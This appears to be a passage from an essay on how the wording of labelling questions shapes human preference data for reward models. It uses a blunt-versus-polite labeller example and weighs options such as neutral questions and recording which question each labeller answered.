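A more basic objection is that a new question may measure a different preference. The researchers say that they change only how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward function. That holds in the experiment because people learned the rewards as part of the rules. It may not hold when people judge a chatbot by their own values, and the experiment can't test whether it does.

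Suppose again that 60% of labellers prefer a blunt response and 40% a polite one, and that the blunt one is slightly more accurate. If the developer tells everyone to judge only accuracy, they all choose the blunt response and the Bradley-Terry model may fit better, but the data no longer show that 40% of people care about politeness. This instruction is fine for measuring accuracy but a mistake if the result is supposed to represent what people want.

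A neutral question may not exist. The paper cites work that treats labels as survey answers, which depend on the question's wording, rather than as measurements of a stable preference. This fits Ghafouri and colleagues' evidence that people form some preferences on the spot. A developer can at least show the finished system to people who had no training and answered no leading questions, and check whether they like what it does.

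Another proposal is to collect answers to several questions and fit a suitable model to each. For example, people judging outcomes will say that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while people judging decisions will say that buying the ticket was a mistake. A system that learns from both kinds of answer needs a record of which question each person answered.
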